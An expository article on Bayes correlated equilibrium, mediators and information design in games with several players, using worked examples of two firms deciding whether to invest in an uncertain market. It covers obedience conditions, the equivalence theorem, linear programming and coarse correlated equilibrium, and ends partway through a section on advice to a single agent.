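# Bayes correlated equilibrium and randomized recommendations in games with several players

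## What are a Bayesian game and a mediator?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model in which several players each choose an action, and the results depend on all their actions and on some fact they are unsure of. The economist John Harsanyi introduced these models in three papers published in 1967 and 1968. A mediator is an outsider who gives the players information or advice before they act. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris worked out, mostly in the 2010s, what a mediator can achieve through advice alone. Their concept, Bayes correlated equilibrium, is roughly a rule for recommending actions that every player wants to follow. The rule may choose recommendations at random, and with several players it sometimes must, even when the mediator has nothing to hide and wants only what is good for the players.

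### Two firms and an uncertain market

Suppose two firms must each decide whether to invest in a new market, at the same time and without talking to each other. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. A firm that stays out gets 0. A firm that invests gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, and if both invest, each gets a bonus of 0.1. The game comes from Bergemann and Morris's survey *Information Design* (2019), which leaves the size of the bonus open.

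| A firm's payoff | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| It invests and so does the other | 0.65 | −0.9 |
| It invests alone | 0.55 | −1 |
| It stays out | 0 | 0 |

The firms are the players, and investing and staying out are their actions. The condition of the market is the state, which affects payoffs and which players may not know. Player $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from a set $A_i$. An action profile $a = (a_1, \dots, a_I)$ lists one action for each of the $I$ players, and $a_{-i}$ lists the actions of everyone except $i$. Player $i$'s payoff is $u_i(a,\theta)$ when the players choose $a$ and the state is $\theta$.

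The even odds are the prior, the probabilities that the players attach to the states before anyone learns anything. The prior is usually written $\psi(\theta)$, so here $\psi(\text{good}) = \psi(\text{bad}) = 1/2$. Almost all of the theory assumes a common prior, meaning that every player starts from the same probabilities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that people sometimes call this the Harsanyi doctrine. Players may still end up with different probabilities, but only because they have seen different things. The assumption is strong, since two real firms with identical reports can disagree about the market, and Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial. It matters for a mediator, who can predict how a firm will react to a message only by knowing the firm's prior.

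A firm that knows only the prior does best to stay out. Its expected payoff from investing is $(0.55 - 1)/2 = -0.225$ if the other firm stays out and $(0.65 - 0.9)/2 = -0.125$ if the other firm also invests.

### Types and Bayes' rule

Players often have private information. Suppose each firm does its own market research, which gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, with errors that are independent between the firms. A player's type, written $t_i$, is what that player privately knows before any mediator speaks. Here each firm has one of two types, "good signal" or "bad signal".

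A player uses Bayes' rule to turn a type into a revised probability for each state. The rule compares how likely the signal was in each state, weighted by how likely the state was to begin with:

$$P(\theta \mid t_i) = \frac{P(t_i \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(t_i \mid \theta')\,\psi(\theta')}.$$

After a good signal, a firm believes the market is good with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 / (0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.8$. After a bad signal, the probability is 0.2. A firm that expects to invest alone breaks even when this probability is $1/1.55$, or about 0.65, so it would invest after a good signal but not at the prior of 0.5.

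Because of the bonus, the firm also needs a belief about the other firm. If it sees a good signal, it believes the other firm has seen one too with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. So a player's type shifts its beliefs about both the world and the other players.

### Nash and Bayes Nash equilibrium

Start with a game in which everybody knows the state, so that payoffs are simply $u_i(a)$. A Nash equilibrium is a choice for each player from which no player gains by departing alone. In symbols, the profile $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

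$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

The choices may also be random, provided that the players make their draws independently of each other. Suppose we change the firms' game so that both know the market is bad and the bonus for investing together is 1.2. A firm that invests alone loses 1, and a firm that invests together with the other gains 0.2. This game has three Nash equilibria: both firms invest, both stay out, or each invests with probability 5/6. In the third, investing has an expected payoff of $-1 + 1.2 \times 5/6 = 0$, the same as staying out, so neither firm has a reason to change its odds. But because the firms draw independently, sometimes only one of them invests.

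The definition of a Nash equilibrium is clearer than the reason players should end up at one. Each firm plays its part only if it believes the other will. Aumann remarks that this sounds like a circular argument to many people.

When players have types, a strategy is a plan $s_i$ that assigns an action $s_i(t_i)$ to each type the player might turn out to have. A Bayes Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that no type of any player gains by departing alone, given what that type believes. Write $\pi(t \mid \theta)$ for the probability of the type profile $t = (t_1, \dots, t_I)$ in state $\theta$. Then for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

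$$\sum_{t_{-i},\theta} u_i\big(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}), \theta\big)\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i} \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_{-i},\theta} u_i\big(a_i', s_{-i}(t_{-i}), \theta\big)\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i} \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta).$$

The product $\pi\psi$ is the joint probability of the state and the types. Dividing both sides by the total probability of type $t_i$ would give the expected payoffs of a player who knows that type, by Bayes' rule. The divisor is the same on both sides, so we can leave it out.

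When the firms' research is right 80 percent of the time, the equilibrium is for each firm to invest after a good signal and stay out after a bad one. If the other firm does this, a firm with a good signal expects $0.8 \times 0.55 - 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.308$ from investing. A firm with a bad signal would expect −0.658.

### The basic game and the information structure

A Bayesian game, or game of incomplete information, consists of a basic game and an information structure. The basic game specifies the players, their actions, the possible states, the payoffs and the common prior. The information structure determines which signals the players receive in each state. It consists of the sets of possible types and the probabilities $\pi(t \mid \theta)$ of the types $t$ in each state $\theta$.

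Separating the basic game from the information lets us vary the information while holding the game fixed. The firms behave very differently depending on what they learn, even though the payoffs don't change.

| What the firms learn | What they do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither ever invests |
| Separate signals, each right 60% of the time | Neither ever invests |
| One shared signal, right 60% of the time | Either both invest after a good signal, or neither ever does |
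| Separate signals, each right 80% of the time | Each invests after its own good signal |
| The state itself | Both invest exactly when the market is good |

In the two 60 percent rows, a good signal makes the market 60 percent likely to be good. That is too low for a firm to invest alone, but high enough if it is sure the other will invest, since its expected payoff is then $0.6 \times 0.65 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.03$. If both firms see the same signal, each can be sure of this as long as it expects the other to act on the signal. If they see separate signals, a firm with a good signal thinks there is only a 52 percent chance that the other's is good too. Investing then loses 0.018 on average, so both firms investing on a good signal is not an equilibrium. An information structure therefore determines both how accurate the players' signals are and what each player can infer about the others'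 information.

The shared signal leaves two equilibria, and the game doesn't determine which one the players will choose. When a mediator's messages allow more than one equilibrium, Bergemann and Morris mostly assume that the players choose the one the mediator prefers, which is convenient and generous to the mediator.

### What a mediator does

A mediator adds to the players' information without changing the basic game. The literature also calls this party an information designer, a sender or a principal. In the short overview *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) contrast this role with that of a mechanism designer, who sets the rules of the game, for example by choosing between two kinds of auction. A government that subsidized investment would change the firms' payoffs. As a mediator, it can only add to what the firms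 know. It cannot force either firm to do anything or erase what they have already learned.

Events run in this order:

1. The mediator chooses a rule for sending messages and commits to it.
2. Chance settles the state.
3. Each player privately learns a type, if the information structure provides any.
4. Each player receives a message drawn according to the mediator's rule.
5. The players choose their actions, using their types and the messages.
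6. The players receive their payoffs.

The messages could take any form, but it is enough to consider recommended actions, because every message leads to some action and we can label it with that action.

Suppose the firms have done no research, and a government agency that wants investment adopts the following rule. If the market is good, it recommends that both firms invest. If the market is bad, then with probability 1/4 it recommends that both invest, and otherwise it recommends that both stay out. A firm that hears "invest" applies Bayes' rule and finds that the market is good with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8$. If the other firm follows the advice, this firm's expected payoff from also following it is $0.8 \times 0.65 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.34$. A firm that hears "stay out" knows that the market is bad. So both firms follow the advice, even though they know that the agency sometimes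 recommends investing in a bad market.

This is why the commitment in step 1 matters so much. Once the agency learned that the market was bad, it would always want to recommend investing anyway. If the firms expected that, they would learn nothing from the recommendation, their belief would stay at one half, and neither would invest. The agency gets more investment because it can't go back on its commitment. Bergemann and Morris point out in their survey that this commitment separates the mediator's problem from models of cheap talk and signaling, in which an informed party picks a message after learning the state. They also admit that the commitment may be hard to believe in many settings, and defend it as a benchmark.

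The mediator need not learn the state, because the messages only have to depend on it. A doctor who orders a diagnostic test does not know whether the patient is ill, but chooses a test that comes out positive with one probability for sick patients and another for healthy ones. Similarly, the agency could commission a market study that always gives a favorable result in a good market and does so a quarter of the time in a bad one, then forward the result unread. A mediator who does this has no private knowledge of the state that might tempt it to change the message, and its commitment amounts to choosing the study and passing on the result.

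The mediator may also be only a metaphor, as in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013). An analyst who cannot observe what the players know imagines a mediator to find out what might happen under any information they could have.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest idea here is that players can correlate their random choices. Robert Aumann published it in 1974, in a paper that Forges and Ray (2024) revisited fifty years later in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. Aumann let players base their actions on related observations of chance events, without an explicit mediator. The now standard version expresses the same idea with a mediator, who draws an action profile and tells each player only that player's own action. If such a rule is obedient and everyone knows the game's payoffs, it is a correlated equilibrium. In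 one two-player game that Aumann discusses, a correlated equilibrium gives each player 5, compared with 4⅔ in the best symmetric Nash equilibrium.

The 1987 paper gave a different reason to study correlated equilibrium. If the players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes expected payoff given what that player knows, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium, whether or not anyone advised them. Hédoin notes that this result depends on the common prior.

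Roger Myerson added private information in a 1982 article. As *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) summarizes it, the principal can observe neither the players' types nor their actions. Myerson showed that the principal loses nothing by having players report their types truthfully and then recommending actions to them. Several people discovered the general principle behind this result in the late 1970s. Myerson recalled in his Nobel Prize lecture that they were building on Aumann's 1974 paper and on work by Allan Gibbard. In *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, Myerson observes that when no player has private information, the condition on the mediator's plan is exactly Aumann's definition of correlated equilibrium.

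Myerson's mediator can pass information among the players but has none of its own. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead studies a sender who controls information about the state and faces a single receiver. In its leading example, a prosecutor can raise a rational judge's conviction rate by choosing which investigation to run, even though the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

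Bergemann and Morris combined the two, with several players and a mediator whose messages can depend on a state that no player knows. Their 2013 paper covered a class of games with a continuum of players, and their 2016 article in *Theoretical Economics* treated finite games in general. They concede in the 2013 paper that giving the mediator knowledge that no player has "seems contrived" if one is inventing an equilibrium concept from scratch. They defend the assumption on the grounds that it yields exactly the outcomes that could arise in Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure.

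## What is a Bayes correlated equilibrium?

A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a recommendation rule that every player wants to follow as long as the others do. The rule is a function $\sigma$, where $\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)$ is the probability that the mediator recommends the action profile $a$ when the players' types are $t$ and the state is $\theta$. For each $t$ and $\theta$, these probabilities add up to 1. The mediator draws a profile according to them and tells each player $i$ only their own action, $a_i$.

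If the two firms do no market research, they have no types, and the agency's rule is $\sigma(\text{both invest} \mid \text{good}) = 1$, $\sigma(\text{both invest} \mid \text{bad}) = 1/4$ and $\sigma(\text{both stay out} \mid \text{bad}) = 3/4$. This rule is randomized because the recommendation in a bad market depends on chance. A deterministic rule uses only the probabilities 0 and 1.

Since $\sigma$ depends on $t$, the recommendations can depend on what the players privately know. Bergemann and Morris call a mediator with this power omniscient. A mediator who has to ask the players for their types faces further constraints.

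### The obedience inequality

A player who knows $t_i$ and hears $a_i$ should not be able to gain by doing something else. So for every player $i$, every type $t_i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$, we require

$$\sum_{a_{-i},\,t_{-i},\,\theta} u_i\big((a_i,a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i},\,t_{-i},\,\theta} u_i\big((a_i',a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta),$$

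where $a = (a_i, a_{-i})$ and $t = (t_i, t_{-i})$ on both sides.

Chance picks the state $\theta$ with probability $\psi(\theta)$, then the types with probability $\pi(t \mid \theta)$, and then the mediator recommends $a$ with probability $\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)$. The product of these probabilities is the joint probability of the state, types and recommendations. The sum is over what player $i$ does not know: the other players' recommendations, their types and the state. The left side uses player $i$'s payoff from $a_i$, and the right side uses the payoff from playing $a_i'$ instead.

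The two sides differ only in the action inside $u_i$. The recommendation inside $\sigma$ is still $a_i$ on the right, because disobeying doesn't change the recommendation any player received.

You might have expected conditional probabilities here, since the player has learned something from the recommendation. By Bayes' rule, the player's belief is

$$P(a_{-i},t_{-i},\theta \mid t_i,a_i) = \frac{\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta)}{\sum_{a_{-i}',\,t_{-i}',\,\theta'} \sigma(a_i,a_{-i}' \mid t_i,t_{-i}',\theta')\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i}' \mid \theta')\,\psi(\theta')}.$$

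The denominator is the total probability that player $i$ has type $t_i$ and hears $a_i$. It doesn't depend on what the player does next, so we can leave it out, as in the condition for Bayes Nash equilibrium. If the denominator is zero, the player never hears $a_i$ and the inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$.

This simplification makes the obedience condition linear in $\sigma$. The belief has $\sigma$ in both the numerator and the denominator, but in the obedience inequality each $\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)$ appears only once, multiplied by fixed numbers from the game.

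Under the agency's rule, the left side for a firm that hears "invest" is $0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \times (-0.9) = 0.2125$, and the right side is 0 because staying out pays nothing. Dividing 0.2125 by 0.625, the probability of hearing "invest", gives the firm's expected payoff of 0.34.

### An easy case

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and the state is equally likely to be left or right. Each player earns 1 if both actions match the state and 0 otherwise. The mediator recommends that both players choose the action that matches the state.

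A player who hears "left" knows that the state is left and that the other player also heard "left". Following the recommendation makes the left side of the inequality $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1 = \tfrac12$. Going right while the other player goes left earns 0, so the right side is 0 and the inequality holds. The same reasoning applies to "right". The rule is therefore a Bayes correlated equilibrium, and it gives both players the highest payoff they can get.

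A recommendation rule can satisfy obedience and still give bad advice. Suppose the mediator always recommends the wrong action to both players. Both earn 0, and a player who deviates alone also earns 0 because the other is still taking the wrong action. The obedience inequality therefore holds as $0 \ge 0$. The players would gain by disobeying together, but the definition considers only deviations by one player at a time.

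A rule that recommends the wrong action to one player and the right action to the other fails, because the misled player earns 0 by following the recommendation and would earn 1 by always doing the opposite.

### The equivalence theorem

The discussion so far has involved a mediator, but the main justification for the concept is a theorem about information in general. It is Theorem 1 of Bergemann and Morris (2016), *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. The theorem shows that, for a given basic game and information structure, the Bayes correlated equilibria describe everything the players might do in a Bayes Nash equilibrium if they may also learn other things from any source.

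To state it precisely, let each player $i$ receive an extra message $m_i$ on top of the type $t_i$. Let $\phi(m \mid t,\theta)$ be the probability of the messages $m = (m_1,\dots,m_I)$. The literature calls the sets of messages together with $\phi$ an expansion of the information structure. Player $i$'s strategy $b_i(a_i \mid t_i, m_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each type and message. An outsider who sees the state, the types and the actions, but not the messages, would see the players follow the rule

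$$\sigma(a \mid t,\theta) = \sum_m \phi(m \mid t,\theta) \prod_i b_i(a_i \mid t_i,m_i).$$

The theorem is that a rule $\sigma$ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if, for some expansion, a Bayes Nash equilibrium of the game with that expansion produces $\sigma$ in this way.

The proof has two halves, and neither is hard. Oyama's (2023) lecture notes, *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, give the proof for players without types, and adding types changes little.

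Start with an equilibrium under some expansion. If player $i$ with type $t_i$ ever plays $a_i$ after the message $m_i$, then $a_i$ must be at least as good as any $a_i'$ at that point:

$$\sum_{a_{-i},\,t_{-i},\,m_{-i},\,\theta} \Big[u_i\big((a_i,a_{-i}),\theta\big) - u_i\big((a_i',a_{-i}),\theta\big)\Big] \prod_{j \ne i} b_j(a_j \mid t_j,m_j)\,\phi(m \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta) \ge 0.$$

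Multiplying this by $b_i(a_i \mid t_i,m_i)$ and summing over player $i$'s messages $m_i$ gives the obedience inequality. The product now includes every player's strategy and the sum includes every message, so the sum, weighted by $\phi$, equals $\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)$.

If we merge all the messages that lead a player to the same action, the player still wants to take that action. Suppose a consultant grades the market "excellent", "fair" or "poor", and a firm invests after "excellent" or "fair", with expected payoffs of 0.4 and 0.05 respectively. If the consultant just tells the firm to invest in either case, the firm's expected payoff from investing is a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.05. That is positive, so the firm still invests.

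We can check this on the firms that do separate research, each with 80 percent accuracy, by treating the research results as extra messages. In a good market both firms invest with probability 0.64, each invests alone with probability 0.16, and neither invests with probability 0.04. In a bad market the probabilities for both and neither swap places. For a firm that hears "invest", the left side of the obedience inequality is

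$$\tfrac12(0.64 \times 0.65 + 0.16 \times 0.55) - \tfrac12(0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 1) = 0.154.$$

The firm hears "invest" half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.308, the same as after a good research result.

The other half of the proof starts with an obedient rule $\sigma$. Let the extra messages be the recommended actions, so that $\phi = \sigma$, and let every player play the action they are recommended. This is a Bayes Nash equilibrium exactly when no player with type $t_i$ and message $a_i$ can gain by switching to another action $a_i'$. That condition is the obedience inequality, which holds by assumption, so $\sigma$ arises in equilibrium under the expansion $\phi = \sigma$.

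This makes the concept useful to an analyst who knows the game but not the players' information, such as the econometrician in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017).

The theorem applies to games in which the players move once and at the same time. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) shows how it can fail in other games. In the paper's example, player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2 then chooses left or right without seeing player 1's choice.

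| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If we treat the game as simultaneous, bottom is always better for player 1, and the only Bayes correlated equilibrium is bottom and right, where both players get a payoff of 1. But extra information could include player 1's move. If player 2 learns it, player 2 plays left after top and right after bottom, so player 1 chooses top and both get 2.

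A mediator can do even better for player 1 by recommending top or bottom with equal probability, then recommending left to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and right otherwise. This gives player 1 an average of 2.5 and player 2 an average of 1. No information could give player 1 more, since player 2 can always get 1 by choosing right. Makris and Renou restore the theorem for games with several stages by having the mediator make recommendations at every stage, based on what has happened so far.

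### Why the mediator need only recommend actions

The two halves of the proof together show that a mediator loses nothing by sending only recommended actions. Whatever messages the mediator sends, any equilibrium of the resulting game produces an obedient rule $\sigma$, so the mediator could get the same actions in the same circumstances by using $\sigma$ directly. Economists call this kind of result a revelation principle.

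A mediator has no reason to send players more than a recommendation. Bergemann and Morris point out that telling players more than they will use only adds obedience constraints. If the agency's "invest" message also revealed whether the market was good, a firm would have to be willing to invest in a market it knew was bad.

Replacing the messages with recommendations keeps the equilibrium that the mediator intended, but the new game might have other equilibria that the old one lacked. According to *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026), recommending actions is enough in every game only if the mediator can assume that the players will choose the mediator's favorite equilibrium.

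### Special cases

If there is only one state, everyone knows the payoffs and there is nothing to learn about the world. The types also carry no news about payoffs, so we can leave them out. The rule is then a single probability distribution $\sigma(a)$ over action profiles, and the obedience inequality becomes

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}) \ge \sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

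This is Aumann's definition of correlated equilibrium. Take the version of the firms' game in which both know the market is bad and the bonus is 1.2, so that a firm gains 0.2 if both invest and loses 1 if it invests alone. Obedience for firm 1 comes down to two conditions:

$$\sigma(\text{invest, out}) \le 0.2\,\sigma(\text{invest, invest}), \qquad 0.2\,\sigma(\text{out, invest}) \le \sigma(\text{out, out}).$$

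Firm 2 has two similar conditions. The Nash equilibrium in which each firm invests with probability 5/6 gives the four profiles probabilities of 25/36, 5/36, 5/36 and 1/36, so both conditions hold with equality. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the conditions because, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) explains, independent draws mean that a player's own recommendation carries no information about the others. Many rules that are not Nash equilibria also satisfy them, such as recommending that both firms invest half the time and that both stay out the other half.

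If there is only one player, who has no type, the rule is $\sigma(a \mid \theta)$, and choosing the best obedient rule for the mediator is the Bayesian persuasion problem of Kamenica and Gentzkow. Suppose there is only one firm, which gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one. Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the agency recommends investing in each state. The firm obeys "invest" if $0.55\,p_G \ge p_B$, and it then obeys "stay out" too. On a graph of $p_B$ and $p_G$, the obedient rules form a triangle with these corners:

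| Corner | $p_B$ | $p_G$ | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm never invests | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| The firm invests only in a good market | 0 | 1 | The state |
| The firm invests as often as possible | 0.55 | 1 | Something in between |

At the last corner, a firm told to invest believes the market is good with probability $1/1.55$, the probability at which it breaks even.

A Bayes Nash equilibrium is also a special case of a Bayes correlated equilibrium. If each player's recommendation depends only on that player's own type, and the draws are independent, the players learn nothing new from the recommendations. Obedience is then the same as the Bayes Nash equilibrium condition, and *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) defines a Bayes Nash equilibrium as an obedient strategy profile. Every game with finitely many players, types and actions has a Bayes Nash equilibrium,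 so it also has a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

Finally, we can require the rule to depend on the state only through the players' types. The economist Françoise Forges called the result a Bayesian solution. Its mediator, like Myerson's, has no information about the state beyond the players' types.

### Convexity and the linear program

If two rules $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are both obedient, then so is any weighted average $\lambda\sigma + (1-\lambda)\sigma'$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The obedience inequalities are linear in the rule, so adding $\lambda$ times the inequalities for $\sigma$ to $1-\lambda$ times those for $\sigma'$ gives the inequalities for the average. The set of Bayes correlated equilibria is therefore convex.

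To average two rules, the mediator tosses a weighted coin to decide which one to use and doesn't tell the players how it landed. A player who would obey under either rule will also obey without knowing which one is in use. An average of Nash equilibria, however, may not be a Nash equilibrium. In the game with the bonus of 1.2, "both invest" and "both stay out" are Nash equilibria, but players who choose independently can't produce a fifty-fifty mixture of the two.

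Since the players, types, states and actions are finite in number, there are finitely many inequalities, and the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners like the triangle above. If the mediator's payoff is $v(a,\theta)$, the best rule solves

$$\max_\sigma \sum_{a,t,\theta} v(a,\theta)\,\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta)$$

subject to the obedience inequalities, $\sum_a \sigma(a \mid t,\theta) = 1$ for each $t$ and $\theta$, and $\sigma \ge 0$. Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely unless it becomes very large.

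With two firms and the bonus of 0.1, suppose the agency wants as many firms as possible to invest. We can consider only rules that treat the firms alike. If a lopsided rule were best, swapping the firms' names would give an equally good rule, and by convexity the average of the two would be obedient and equally good.

Let $p_2^G$ be the joint probability that the market is good and both firms invest. Let $p_1^G$ be the joint probability that it is good and only firm 1 invests, which is also the figure for firm 2. Define $p_2^B$ and $p_1^B$ in the same way for a bad market. The agency maximizes the expected number of firms that invest, $2(p_2^G + p_1^G + p_2^B + p_1^B)$. Obedience for "invest" requires

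$$0.9\,p_2^B + p_1^B \le 0.65\,p_2^G + 0.55\,p_1^G,$$

and each state has a total probability of one half, so $p_2^G + 2p_1^G \le \tfrac12$ and likewise for the bad market. Obedience for "stay out" holds automatically here.

Multiplying the obedience condition by $2/0.9$ gives $2p_2^B + 2p_1^B \le 1.44\,p_2^G + 1.22\,p_1^G$. Adding $2p_2^G + 2p_1^G$ to both sides shows that the expected number of investing firms is at most $3.44\,p_2^G + 3.22\,p_1^G$. This is at most $3.44\,(p_2^G + 2p_1^G)$, which is at most 1.72 because $p_2^G + 2p_1^G \le 1/2$.

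The agency reaches this bound by recommending that both firms invest whenever the market is good, and also with probability $0.65/0.9 \approx 0.72$ when it is bad. By comparison, an average of 1.25 firms invest under the rule with probability 1/4, and 1 if the agency reveals the state. Under the optimal rule, however, each firm's expected payoff is 0, even when it is told to invest.

The polytope doesn't depend on the mediator's objective. An agency that cared only about the firms' total payoff would be bound by the same inequalities but choose a different point, where both firms invest exactly when the market is good.

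### What obedience adds to weaker conditions

Obedience is a demand at a particular moment, after the player has heard the recommendation. A weaker condition, which Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978, asks only that players be willing to sign up in advance. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would do better by committing to one fixed action before hearing anything than by always following the advice. In a game with known payoffs, this means that for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

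$$\sum_a \big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\,\sigma(a) \ge 0.$$

Summing the obedience inequalities over all recommendations $a_i$ gives this condition, so every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The converse is false, and *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) gives a small game as a counterexample. The column player always gets 0, so they are indifferent among all outcomes. The table gives the row player's payoffs and the probability of each pair of recommendations.

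| Row player's action | Payoff against left | Payoff against right | Probability with left | Probability with right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Always following the advice gives the row player $\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 3$. Committing to top also gives 3, because the column player goes left three quarters of the time. Committing to bottom gives 3, and committing to middle gives 2. The row player therefore can't gain by refusing the advice in advance, and the rule is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But half the time the recommendation is "middle", which gives 2 when bottom would certainly give 3, so a row player who is free to reconsider after hearing it will disobey.

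*The power of mediators* (2025) describes coarse correlated equilibrium as requiring a mediator with the "somewhat unnatural" power to force players to follow recommendations they have already received. But *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) notes that when bidders learn by trial and error and measure their regret only against fixed bids, their behavior converges to the larger set of coarse equilibria rather than to the set of Bayes correlated equilibria.

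*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) adds a requirement to obedience, that players must still be content after they see what everyone else did. Obedience alone allows players to regret their actions afterward. For example, a firm that is told to invest will wish it had stayed out if it later learns that the market was bad.

Why should obedience be the right place to stop? Brandl answers for games with known payoffs by listing properties that a theory of recommendations ought to have. The theory assigns to each game a set of rules that the players would follow. It should find at least one rule in every game, the set should be convex, and it should not jump when payoffs change slightly. Three further axioms do most of the work:

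- Rationality: the mediator never recommends an action that is worse than some other action whatever the others do. The rule in the table breaks this axiom.
- Consistency: if players would follow a rule in each of two games, they would follow it in a lottery between those games, where the payoffs are the averages.
- Consequentialism: suppose we add an exact copy of one of a player's actions, and the mediator tosses the same coin every time to decide which copy to name. Players who would follow the original rule should then follow the new one, and vice versa.

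Brandl proves that correlated equilibrium is the only theory with all of these properties. Nash equilibrium has all of them except convexity.

If the mediator doesn't use the same coin every time to choose between two copies of an action, the choice can reveal what the other players will do. Suppose the row player earns 1 for matching the column player and 0 otherwise, and the column player is equally likely to go left or right. If the mediator always recommends left, the row player can do no better and so obeys. Now add left*, a copy of left with the same payoffs, and suppose the mediator recommends it only when the column player is going right. A row player who hears "left*" then knows that the column player is going right, and does better by going right too.

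If players ignored such clues, a theory could require them to follow the advice however the mediator chose between the copies. Brandl shows that if this stronger requirement replaces consequentialism, a weaker axiom replaces rationality, and the other axioms stay, the only theory left is coarse correlated equilibrium. The weaker axiom requires only that an action that is always best is recommended at least some of the time. If the full rationality axiom is used instead of the weaker one, no theory satisfies all the axioms. Obedience therefore adds to the coarse condition that players draw conclusions from the recommendation they hear and are free to act on them.

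The result depends on the convexity axiom, which Nash equilibrium does not satisfy. Brandl leaves open whether Nash and correlated equilibrium are the only theories that satisfy the remaining axioms.

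## When should advice to a single agent be randomized?

With only one player there is nobody to mediate between, so it is more natural to speak of an adviser and an agent. For an agent without private information, the obedience inequality reduces to the following, for every recommended action $a$ and alternative $a'$:

$$\sum_\theta \big[u(a,\theta) - u(a',\theta)\big]\,\sigma(a \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta) \ge 0.$$

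### Obedient rules without randomness

A single agent always has an obedient deterministic rule. For example, the adviser can recommend the action that is best for the agent in each state. Then $\sigma(a \mid \theta)$ is positive only where $u(a,\theta) \ge u(a',\theta)$, so every term in the sum is at least zero. The adviser can also recommend the action that is best under the prior, whatever the state. This recommendation carries no information, so the inequality only requires that $a$ be at least as good as $a'$ on average, which is true because $a$ is best under the prior.

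Many other deterministic rules lie between these two. An adviser can hide information without randomizing by sorting the states into groups and recommending the action that is best on average within each group. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of a school that may improve its students' job outcomes by issuing only coarse grades. These grades hide differences between students, but the school need not assign them at random.

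If the agent has private information that the adviser also knows, the adviser can do all this separately for each type.

### Advisers who share the agent's goal, or oppose it

Suppose the adviser's payoff is the same as the agent's. The adviser then wants to maximize

$$\sum_\theta \psi(\theta) \sum_a \sigma(a \mid \theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

The inner sum is a weighted average of the payoffs $u(a,\theta)$ in state $\theta$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The probabilities in one state don't affect the sum in any other, so we can optimize each state separately by putting all the weight on the best action there. This gives the first rule above, which is obedient even though we didn't impose obedience. Randomizing can't improve on this rule, and it does equally well only if it mixes actions that are tied for best for the agent in a given state.

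The argument also works if the adviser's and the agent's payoffs differ, as long as the two agree on which action is best in every state.

An adviser whose interests are exactly opposed to the agent's also gains nothing by randomizing. The agent can always ignore the advice and do what is best under the prior, so no obedient rule can push the agent's expected payoff below what the agent would get with no advice. Since the adviser's payoff is the negative of the agent's, the adviser can't do better than silence. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) proves that the adviser reveals nothing whenever payoffs are zero-sum.

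### An adviser who always wants investment

The remaining case is an adviser whose interests conflict with the agent's only some of the time. The single firm in the earlier example gains 0.55 by investing in a good market and loses 1 by investing in a bad one. If the agency gets 1 when the firm invests and 0 when it doesn't, whatever the market, the two disagree only when the market is bad.

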